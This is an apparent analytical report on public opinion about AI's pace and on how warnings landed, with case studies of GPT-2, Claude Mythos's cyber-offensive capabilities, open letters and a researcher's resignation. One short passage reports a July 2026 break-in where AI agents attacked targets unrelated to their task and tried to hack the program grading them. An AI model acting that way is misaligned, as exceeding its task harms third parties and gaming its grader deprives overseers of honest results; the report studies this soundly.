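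Questions with only two answers make the public look especially cautious. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll that asked whether companies should develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, or develop it quickly, even if that leads to mistakes. Seventy-seven per cent preferred slowly. Fox News found in December 2025 that about eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while two in ten wanted to move rapidly to stay ahead of China. Trump and many AI executives rely on the China argument, but it did not attract noticeably more support than the argument about breakthroughs.

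| Poll | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, 2025 | Slowly and right first time, or quickly with mistakes | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of China | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Too quickly, about right, too slowly, not sure | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options for AI companies | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |

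Someone who thinks the current pace is about right can still prefer "slowly" to "quickly with mistakes", because they may believe that companies are already being careful. The two-way questions therefore measure general attitudes to caution. Pew's question is a better guide to how many people want a change, because it compares the ideal pace with the actual one. Quinnipiac's question is the most informative of the four on the choice between slowing and stopping.

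Every version leaves out how much people would give up. "Even if it slows down AI development" could mean a delay of a week or of ten years. A choice experiment can estimate the limit. People choose between pairs of imaginary policies, and researchers randomly vary features such as the strictness of safety tests and the length of the delay. In an invented example, 80 per cent prefer strict testing to light testing when it delays new models by six months, 65 per cent when the delay is a year, and 50 per cent when it is three years. The typical person would then accept a delay of up to about three years in return for strict tests. Politicians who have to set a deadline need such a figure, but a poll in which 86 per cent support safety standards cannot provide one.

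Very few people want AI to move faster, however pollsters word the question. The share who thought it was moving too slowly was 1 per cent in YouGov's poll, 2 per cent in Pew's and 8 per cent in AP-NORC's.

### Outside the United States

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. In the spring of 2025, Pew surveyed 25 countries and found that a median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure was about half in the United States and Italy, and only 16 per cent in South Korea. The same warning from a Californian company may therefore reach people whose existing levels of concern are very different, and American polls are a poor guide to how Koreans would react.

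People outside the United States also support political action. In Battiston and colleagues' 2024 survey, which covered Germany, Italy and one other country, most people in the control group wanted politicians to intervene. Both surveys predate Mythos and the break-ins, so they provide a baseline for other countries but can't show whether people there reacted to the warnings of 2026.

### Why concern has not made AI a top issue

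A mid-2026 poll by The Argument, an American online magazine, found that 27 per cent of respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent ranked AI among their top two issues. Even if that 6 per cent all thought extinction was likely, more than three-quarters of the people who thought so ranked two other issues above AI.

AI looks far more pressing when polls ask about it on its own. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports a Fox News poll from May in which 40 per cent of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 per cent called it very urgent. Voters could call AI urgent without placing it above other issues, such as the cost of living, as they would have to in a ranking. If every voter considered AI the third most important issue,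 all of them might call it urgent, but none would put it in their top two.

Some of the 27 per cent may not have meant their answer very seriously. It is easy to tell a pollster that extinction is likely, and a person who truly expected it soon would presumably worry about little else. But people can sincerely believe in a distant or uncertain catastrophe and still spend their days thinking about rent, as many who expect serious climate change do.

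Low efficacy could also keep AI low on people's list of priorities. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, about its September poll. He feared that self-driving trucks would take his job and mentioned the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said in the report, which Fortune carried. He sees a threat but doesn't believe he can do anything about it, which in Witte's terms is a lack of self-efficacy. One interview is weak evidence, but it fits the focus groups in which Trippenbach and colleagues found that people worried about losing work to AI seldom thought of it as a political matter.

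In AP-NORC's September poll, 39 per cent said that neither party could do a good job of handling AI, while 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more. Voters who see no difference between the parties on an issue have no reason to base their vote on it, however strongly they feel. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found something similar in the spring, when it asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. AI regulation had the largest share of "about the same" answers, at 24 per cent. Democrats and Republicans still differed by 65 points in their answers on AI regulation, but that was the smallest gap of any area.

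Demand for regulation does not depend entirely on fear, either. In the same spring survey, 83 per cent of people who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate it, but so did 43 per cent of those who expected it to be very positive. The warnings of 2026 may have made so little difference to support for rules partly because many people, including some who like the technology, already wanted rules.

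It is unclear whether AI became more salient to voters after September. The polls from late that month have good data on which AI policies people consider important, but someone can call human control of AI "extremely important" and still base their vote on grocery prices. Blue Rose Research's January ranking of issues and The Argument's top-two question use different methods, so comparing their results can't show a trend. Measuring a change would require asking the same ranking question, with the same list of issues, before and after the September warnings.

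A change may show up in local politics before it does in a national list of issues. Opposition to data centres rose 12 points in Annenberg's panel, the largest shift it recorded, and by October Fortune was describing data centres as prominent in major election races. But among the opponents in Quinnipiac's March poll, 72 per cent gave electricity costs as a reason and 64 per cent gave water use, from a list of three that did not include the dangers of AI itself. A candidate who campaigns against a data centre may be responding to worries about AI, bills or both, and her supporters may not have heard of Mythos.

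## Two models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Polls could not isolate the effect of any single warning in 2026. A case study can at least trace one warning from its exact wording to how particular audiences responded. Two cases suit this approach because in each a developer withheld a model and explained why. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months in 2019, and many researchers mocked the decision. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and within hours the US Treasury secretary was warning bank executives about the model.

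### OpenAI's wording in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the program on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and GPT-2 could continue almost any opening with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive posts, and mass-producing spam. The company released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

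OpenAI worded its announcement cautiously, calling the decision an experiment and writing that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It admitted that GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water, that only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics, and that other researchers could reproduce the model. OpenAI withheld the model to give AI researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

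OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement was a hedged statement about how to publish research, but media coverage turned it into a story about a dangerous machine. People remember GPT-2 as the model that was "too dangerous to release", a phrase OpenAI did not use in the announcement. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay in an online magazine about AI, uses the phrase to describe the coverage.

The announcement also gave people outside AI research little to do. OpenAI wrote that the public would need to be more sceptical of text found online and that governments should consider monitoring the spread of AI, but it proposed nothing that people could install, repair or vote for.

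### Mockery and imitation

Some of the mockery appears in *A new, more powerful model by OpenAI*, a discussion on the forum of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning. One commenter pointed out that we drive cars even though people can use them to run others over. Another asked if it was "time to change their marketing name", apparently a joke about the "Open" in OpenAI. A third thought the model was just a bigger language model trained on better text, and that some of the researchers' claims were misleading.

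Others were more impressed. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), by a former OpenAI intern, discusses the accusation that the company was generating hype. The writer was "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns, having worked on similar systems in 2016, when it was hard to find a single plausible sentence in their output.

The Gradient's first essay urged OpenAI to release the model. The magazine also ran a defence of withholding it, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered how people might misuse their releases. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published by fast.ai the day after the announcement, made a case for release but did not claim to know the right answer. Its author agreed that judging the risk of misuse takes expertise from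 well outside AI.

Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington adopted staged releases similar to OpenAI's, according to the company's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. More than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 by August 2019, but nobody had yet published a full-sized version. A student in Munich who had planned to publish his copy changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

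These laboratories and the forum commenters read the same text but reacted differently. The laboratories treated the warning as a reason to attach conditions to publication, which is closest to the slow reading, while the commenters leaned towards the sales-pitch reading. Too few comments survive to show how common either view was.

### What OpenAI later found

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it also contains evidence that the model could write convincing text and could be misused. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the version released in May. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt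 GPT-2 to write propaganda.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people talking about misusing the model but no sign that they were building anything. Most seemed to understand little about the technology, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believe that media attention after the announcement had prompted this talk. If so, the publicity around the warning gave some people the idea of doing what OpenAI feared. Experiments on AI warnings have not measured this side effect.

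OpenAI's search would have missed governments and sophisticated criminal groups, since they would not discuss their plans on a public forum. The company was also evaluating its own decision. Evidence of misuse would have justified the warning but made the later releases look reckless.

In the following years, sceptics often responded to new AI warnings by pointing out that OpenAI had once thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release. The comparison is especially tempting for Mythos because three of the seven people credited on the original GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic.

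The comparison makes a fair point about track records, but OpenAI had expressed a concern without predicting an attack by any particular date. People later used GPT-2's successors to write spam and propaganda, so the warning may have been premature but not wrong.

### Anthropic's wording in 2026

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, describes the remedy before the danger. Its opening paragraph names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, that had joined Anthropic to secure the world's most important software. It then explains that Anthropic had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws.

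Anthropic wrote that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The programmers who maintain the software had already fixed both.

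Anthropic limited access because it expected other developers to have similar models before long, including some that might not deploy them safely. It warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Project Glasswing was therefore meant to give defenders a head start. Besides the 11 partners, more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

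On the same day, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) advised defenders without access to Mythos to search their software for flaws using models already on sale, install security updates faster, and decide in advance how to handle a serious flaw in a product that nobody supports any more. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult "transitional period".

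This design fits Witte's theory. It combines a severe threat, a reason to think the response works (the model that finds a flaw can also help fix it), and steps a security team could start that week. OpenAI's 2019 announcement offered newspaper editors and ordinary readers nothing comparable.

A suspicious reader could also find a sales pitch in it. Anthropic published the model's record scores on programming tests and the price participants would pay once their free credits ran out. Carlini and colleagues advertised job openings. There was less support for reading it as a call to slow down, because Anthropic did not ask anyone to train models more slowly. It wrote that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI, and that it eventually wanted customers to use models like Mythos at scale. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards,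 to the general public.

Outsiders could check little of this at first. More than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would have helped criminals. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of certain reports, which would later let anyone confirm that Anthropic had possessed those reports in April, but not that the flaws described in them were serious.

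### Banks, regulators and software makers

Financial authorities almost immediately treated the warning as a reason to prepare. Hours after the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called financial executives together to warn them about Mythos. Several large American banks then began testing it. The Bank of Canada summoned major lenders the next day. By the end of April, India's finance minister had met banks to discuss the threat, and participants at a meeting hosted by Japan's financial regulator had agreed to form a working group. Australia's banking regulator also held several meetings with banks. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access, which shows some sympathy for conditions on release.

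Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the same kind of advice after testing the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level security exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

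AISI recommended basic precautions such as regular updates, strict access controls, and thorough logging. It also explained that its simulations were easier than real attacks because they had no human defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.

Two weeks after the limited release, Mozilla announced that it had used Mythos to find and patch 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the first partners, about 50 organisations, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 more.

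Anthropic's wording probably doesn't explain all of this. Banks lose money when criminals break in, and central banks are supposed to worry about threats to banks, so both had reasons to prepare however Anthropic phrased its announcement. The company had also reportedly warned government officials privately in March, and a leak had revealed the model's existence on 26 March. A regulator who acted on 8 April may have been responding to a confidential briefing.

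Access to the model was another incentive. Companies that joined Project Glasswing received a powerful tool as well as a warning, and companies that were left out wanted such a tool too. The French developer Mistral AI began work on a model for European banks that had no access to Mythos. The banks' interest fits both the "prepare" and the "sales pitch" readings, since a bank that believes it is in danger will want to buy protection.

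The press framed the story in several ways. The *New York Times* put Anthropic's word "reckoning" in its headline on 7 April, while *Wired* reported that the company was teaming up with rivals to stop AI from hacking everything. By May, the *New York Times* was reporting that whether Mythos was really that scary depended on whom you asked. The Annenberg panel suggests that the average American hardly noticed the story.

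### Security specialists disagree

Many of the people best able to judge the warning were unconvinced by parts of it. Mohammad Ahmad took the middle view stated in the title of his article, *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat but it doesn't rewrite the rules* (WVU E-News, 2026). In *Mythos or mirage*, Jowers (2026) urged security architects to "look past the marketing" to the burdens such a model would create for them. Jowers had an interest of his own, since he was writing for Airbus Protect, which sells security services.

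Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program that huge numbers of devices use to transfer data, could check the claims against his own code. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, reports that Stenberg's team received five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos in May. After hours of checking, one low-severity flaw remained. Programmers have examined curl unusually closely for years, so the low count there does not mean that Mythos would find as few flaws in a hospital's software.

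Anthropic's technical material also qualifies some of its headline claims. The main announcement presented the FFmpeg flaw as one of three leading examples, but Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. In a test with known Firefox flaws, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while the previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts. But the test used a stripped-down copy of Firefox without its usual layers of protection, and nearly all the successes depended on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since repaired. Without those two flaws, the success rate fell from 72 per cent to below 5 per cent.

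Much of the disagreement comes from conflating the ability to find a flaw with the ability to turn it into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguished the two, gathered about 15 benchmarks, and concluded that Mythos was a major advance in building attacks. Older models were already good at finding flaws, as Carlini and colleagues agreed. In one independent test, all eight open models found a flaw that Anthropic had publicised as a Mythos discovery. This shows that Mythos was not the only model able to find such flaws, but it does not contradict Epoch AI's conclusion about building attacks.

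Anthropic's forecast that others would catch up came true quickly, leaving defenders a head start of about five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic on 29 September that comparable models "have now arrived". They meant GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download and run. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that in one set of 410 attempts to build working attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI and may like to portray it as careless, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model of its kind for cyber operations.

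### More flaws found than fixed

Defenders found more flaws. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic, reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) covers Microsoft's October updates, which alone fixed more flaws than the company had in any previous full year. Microsoft also credits language models for the volume.

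Anthropic's direct share of publicly catalogued flaws looks small. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 of them to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total at that point. Its author, Patrick Garrity, had wondered since the launch whether Project Glasswing was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign". But his count leaves out any flaws that a partner such as Microsoft found with Mythos in its own products and fixed without crediting Anthropic.

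The open-source part of the project is easier to follow because Anthropic keeps a public record of it. Cornelißen compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's and found that the two companies had counted different things.

| Anthropic's open-source findings, 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
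| Patched by maintainers, whether or not they replied | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

Garrity divides the last number by the first and gets a repair rate of 0.6 per cent, which looks to him like "a staggering failure". Dividing the 629 patched flaws by the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported gives 12 per cent, about twenty times as much. The higher figure is a better measure of whether maintainers acted on the warnings, because they cannot repair flaws they haven't been told about. The lower one also reflects how many flaws had not been reported to them. The trade press mostly reported the lower figure, for example in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

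Neither rate improved much in the autumn. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixes in early September. Two months later, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidate flaws and marked only 15 more as fixed. The company blames a shortage of reviewers. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that staff and contractors had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 candidates by October. Anthropic therefore offered to send maintainers who asked for them findings that no human had reviewed.

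The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Anthropic's ledger gives a validity rate of 94.2 per cent, but this covers only the 6,376 flaws that outside firms checked, and it counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. In April, contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. But Cornelißen cites a VulnCheck analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3 per cent those ratings. Maintainers know how people use their software, which contractors may not, though overworked maintainers may also be tempted to understate a problem.

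According to VulnCheck, of 34 later reports to curl that had become public, the maintainers rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor, and nine were still pending. In October curl stopped taking private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. The maintainers may have reached Witte's critical point, where a threat outweighs people's confidence that they can deal with it. By then the main obstacle to preparation was a lack of time, which better wording would not have fixed.

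Anthropic responded by giving maintainers less time to fix flaws. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainer privately and publish the details after a deadline. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts that deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic argues that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it will not stay secret for months. VulnCheck's figures partly support this, since findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,650 in two months. Anthropic promises to include a patch or workaround where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports.

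Anthropic seems to have followed its own advice. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports repairs to the company's own systems. These repairs are separate from the open-source count.

### Why few attacks are hard to interpret

Attackers used only a small proportion of these many flaws. VulnCheck found that they had exploited two of the 442 credited to Anthropic. According to Clubic, VulnCheck also found that the share of all recorded flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 per cent. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote on 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

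The steady 1.4 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026. The number of exploited flaws therefore roughly doubled too, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. If AI had mostly found trivial flaws of no use to criminals, the share should have fallen. However, a count of exploited flaws does not measure how many organisations were harmed or how badly, and attackers may still use flaws recorded late in the year.

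If serious attacks were rarer than Anthropic's warning had led people to expect, the repairs could have worked or the danger could have been exaggerated. As with Y2K, the low number of incidents would not be evidence for one explanation over the other.

Successful preparation is the weaker explanation for the lack of GPT-2 misuse. Hardly anyone had built defences against machine-written text by November 2019, and OpenAI considered its own detector, which caught about 95 per cent of such text, too unreliable to use alone. Solaiman and colleagues gave a simpler explanation, that it was still difficult to make the model produce convincing messages consistently without a person checking them.

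In the Mythos case, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws reported to them, so repairs cannot explain why attackers left the rest alone. Secrecy might explain it, because most of those flaws were still unpublished and attackers would have had to find them independently. Partners' repairs to their own products may also have protected far more people than the open-source repairs did. If the warning was right, attacks on the remaining flaws should increase as models like GLM-5.3 spread.

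Researchers could compare organisations that had early access to Mythos with similar ones that did not. The invented figures below show serious break-ins per 1,000 organisations in the year before and the year after comparable models became public.

| What really happened | With early access | Without early access |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real and preparation worked | 10, then 11 | 10, then 20 |
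| The danger was real and preparation failed | 10, then 20 | 10, then 20 |
| The warning was exaggerated | 10, then 11 | 10, then 11 |

The real comparison would be messier because Anthropic's first partners include some of the best-defended companies in the world. The organisations that joined in June would make a fairer test group. Repairs also protect organisations outside Project Glasswing, as when Microsoft fixes Windows and hospitals that use it become safer. Break-ins might then stay low in both groups even though the danger was real, and a researcher who looked only at the table would wrongly conclude that Anthropic had exaggerated it.

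Decoys avoid that problem. Security researchers already run isolated computers only to attract attackers, and they could leave some without the repairs made since April. If attackers broke into these far more often than into repaired copies, using flaws nobody had exploited before comparable models spread, that would be good evidence that the repairs were preventing attacks. If attackers ignored both, the case that the danger was exaggerated would be stronger, though attackers might simply be slow to adopt new tools.

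Anthropic's new deadlines will provide another test. It has given maintainers 30 more days to deal with overdue serious flaws, and then plans to publish the reports whether or not a patch exists. Researchers can then compare how quickly attackers use these flaws with how quickly they used equally serious ones published in earlier years. Because the published reports will give attackers the details, the comparison would show more about how fast they can act on a known flaw than about their ability to find new ones.

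## Letters and resignations that asked for a slowdown

OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in April 2026 warned about models they were withholding. Others who gave warnings had no model to withhold, or wanted someone else to act, so they signed open letters or resigned in public. Most of their letters and resignation statements include a request, so readers can compare it with what the press and the public heard.

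### The pause letter and the people who signed it

In its letter of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The laboratories were supposed to spend the six months writing shared safety rules with outside experts. Companies could keep selling and improving smaller systems, and the Institute wrote that it did not want a pause in AI development in general. But people soon called it "the pause letter", and anyone who knew only the name could take it for a demand to end the technology.

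For *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), two MIT students wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

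These signatories wanted to draw attention to a more general worry about the speed of AI development. Some were thinking of developers, who could not slow down alone without falling behind. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". The roboticist Alan Winfield was thinking of regulators, and said a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Others wanted to alert the public.

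The 37 signatories may not be typical, since those who disagreed with parts of the letter had more reason to explain themselves. Struckman and Kupiec also questioned them weeks after publication, when no leading laboratory had announced a pause, and some may have forgotten how hopeful they had been. Even so, the study shows that a reader could understand the letter and still be wrong about what many of its signatories wanted.

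### A statement with no remedy and a ban with conditions

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but proposed no measures. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. Leaving out a remedy made agreement easier, because people who wanted a ban and people building the next model could both accept the sentence. It also left readers to guess what the signatories wanted. In the dissertation experiment on catastrophic risks, the article that described only dangers produced the most support for a pause, so some readers of the statement may have settled on a pause as the remedy, though several of its best-known signatories rejected one.

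In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than it had in 2023 and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Of these texts, this one came closest to a demand to stop, but the ban would have covered a technology that did not yet exist, and a supporter could go on using and improving chatbots. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Many headlines began with the names of two people who did, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, which left less space for the conditions for lifting the ban.

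In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained why the 2023 proposal for a pause had not convinced him. The idea "made little sense back then", he wrote, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

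### Three requests in one summer

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face. In Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared what a more capable swarm might do.

The staff statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came a week later. It argues that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society might need "the option to buy time". It adds that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone at once do not exist. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to use them yet.

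As in 2023, some signatories wanted more than the text asked for. In a comment beside his signature, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had moved to Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios. The text asked for a means of slowing down but did not require anyone to use it, so it could satisfy both Gao and Altman. The list of signatories grew from 1,134 names on the first day to the 1,324 that Willison recorded in early August.

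Both companies also linked slowing down with preparing. Altman spoke of pacing development so that society had time to "harden around these new capability levels", and Anthropic welcomed the ability to slow AI "so society can prepare". Both saw slowing down as a way to gain time to build defences, so a listener who heard only the advice to prepare or only the request to slow down would have missed half of the message.

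Jacob Coxon's resignation was much blunter. On the evening of 8 September the 27-year-old researcher published seven posts on X. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's commentary, describes most of them. Coxon began by accusing OpenAI and Anthropic, where he had worked on the early stages of training models, of "gambling with our lives". He then wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the sixth post he wrote that fixing the problem "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Such a ban lies somewhere between stopping and slowing, since existing models would stay in use and the ban would end.

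Colleagues supported Coxon within hours, but mostly by agreeing with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic had no plan "clearly on track" to prevent it. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff said the laboratories should slow down, but none of the replies that paddo quotes endorses a temporary ban.

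Amodei published his own plan on 12 September. He wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
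- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way of such agreements.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before models became critically powerful. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. Both men wanted slower progress, so paddo went too far in claiming that they agreed only on the diagnosis and that Amodei "prescribed the opposite". They differed on whether improvement should stop completely for a while, and on who should decide. Coxon objected to a private company making such choices, whereas Amodei's first step lets Anthropic set its own pace while evaluators watch. Amodei's other two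 steps would give governments part of the decision.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but also proposed legal speed limits on AI that improves itself. In June, his company, Anthropic, had called for a global mechanism that would make a pause possible. These positions are compatible, because someone can want the ability to pause without wanting to pause. But each uses the word "pause" or something close to it, and people who saw only one of them could form quite different ideas of what Anthropic wanted.

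### What survived into the headlines

Reporters described the staff statement fairly accurately. The headlines of SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) and Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) are close to the request, and Stan told readers outright that the statement was not a call to stop. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (2026) called the tools a "slowdown plan". ABC7 Los Angeles, which carried a CNN report, presented the option of a slowdown as a call for one. Washenko's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (2026) used the word "regulation", which does not appear in the request. All five headlines mention a remedy, and none mentions a ban.

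Four headlines about Coxon's resignation left out his remedy, mentioning neither a temporary ban nor any other measure. Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits* and The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) led with the danger. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, used the accusation from his first post. The Week did mention regulation and an industry-wide slowdown later in its article.

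Coverage also made the danger sound greater. Coxon had written that people building AI believed it *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Week summarised this as a warning that the AI race "is accelerating towards human extinction". Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) put the date at 2030 and asked what should be done, but was unsure what a noisy resignation achieved beyond attention.

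Forlini (2026) also complained that Coxon had failed to say what people were supposed to do. The complaint overlooks his sixth post, which did name a measure, but it reasonably describes what most readers got, and the measure was for companies and governments rather than readers. Without a clear request to act on, politicians promoted what they already wanted. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, was already drafting a bill to pause AI development.

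Amodei's remedy got more prominent coverage than Coxon's. The headline of Chen (2026), *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, mentions the remedy but not the danger. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* gave the remedy as much space as Amodei's warning that AI agents could take over the internet. He had put the remedy in his title, while Coxon had put his near the end of a thread and introduced it with "may". The placement of a remedy therefore seems to affect whether it reaches the public. Alternatively, the press may cover a chief executive for his plan and a researcher who quits for his resignation.

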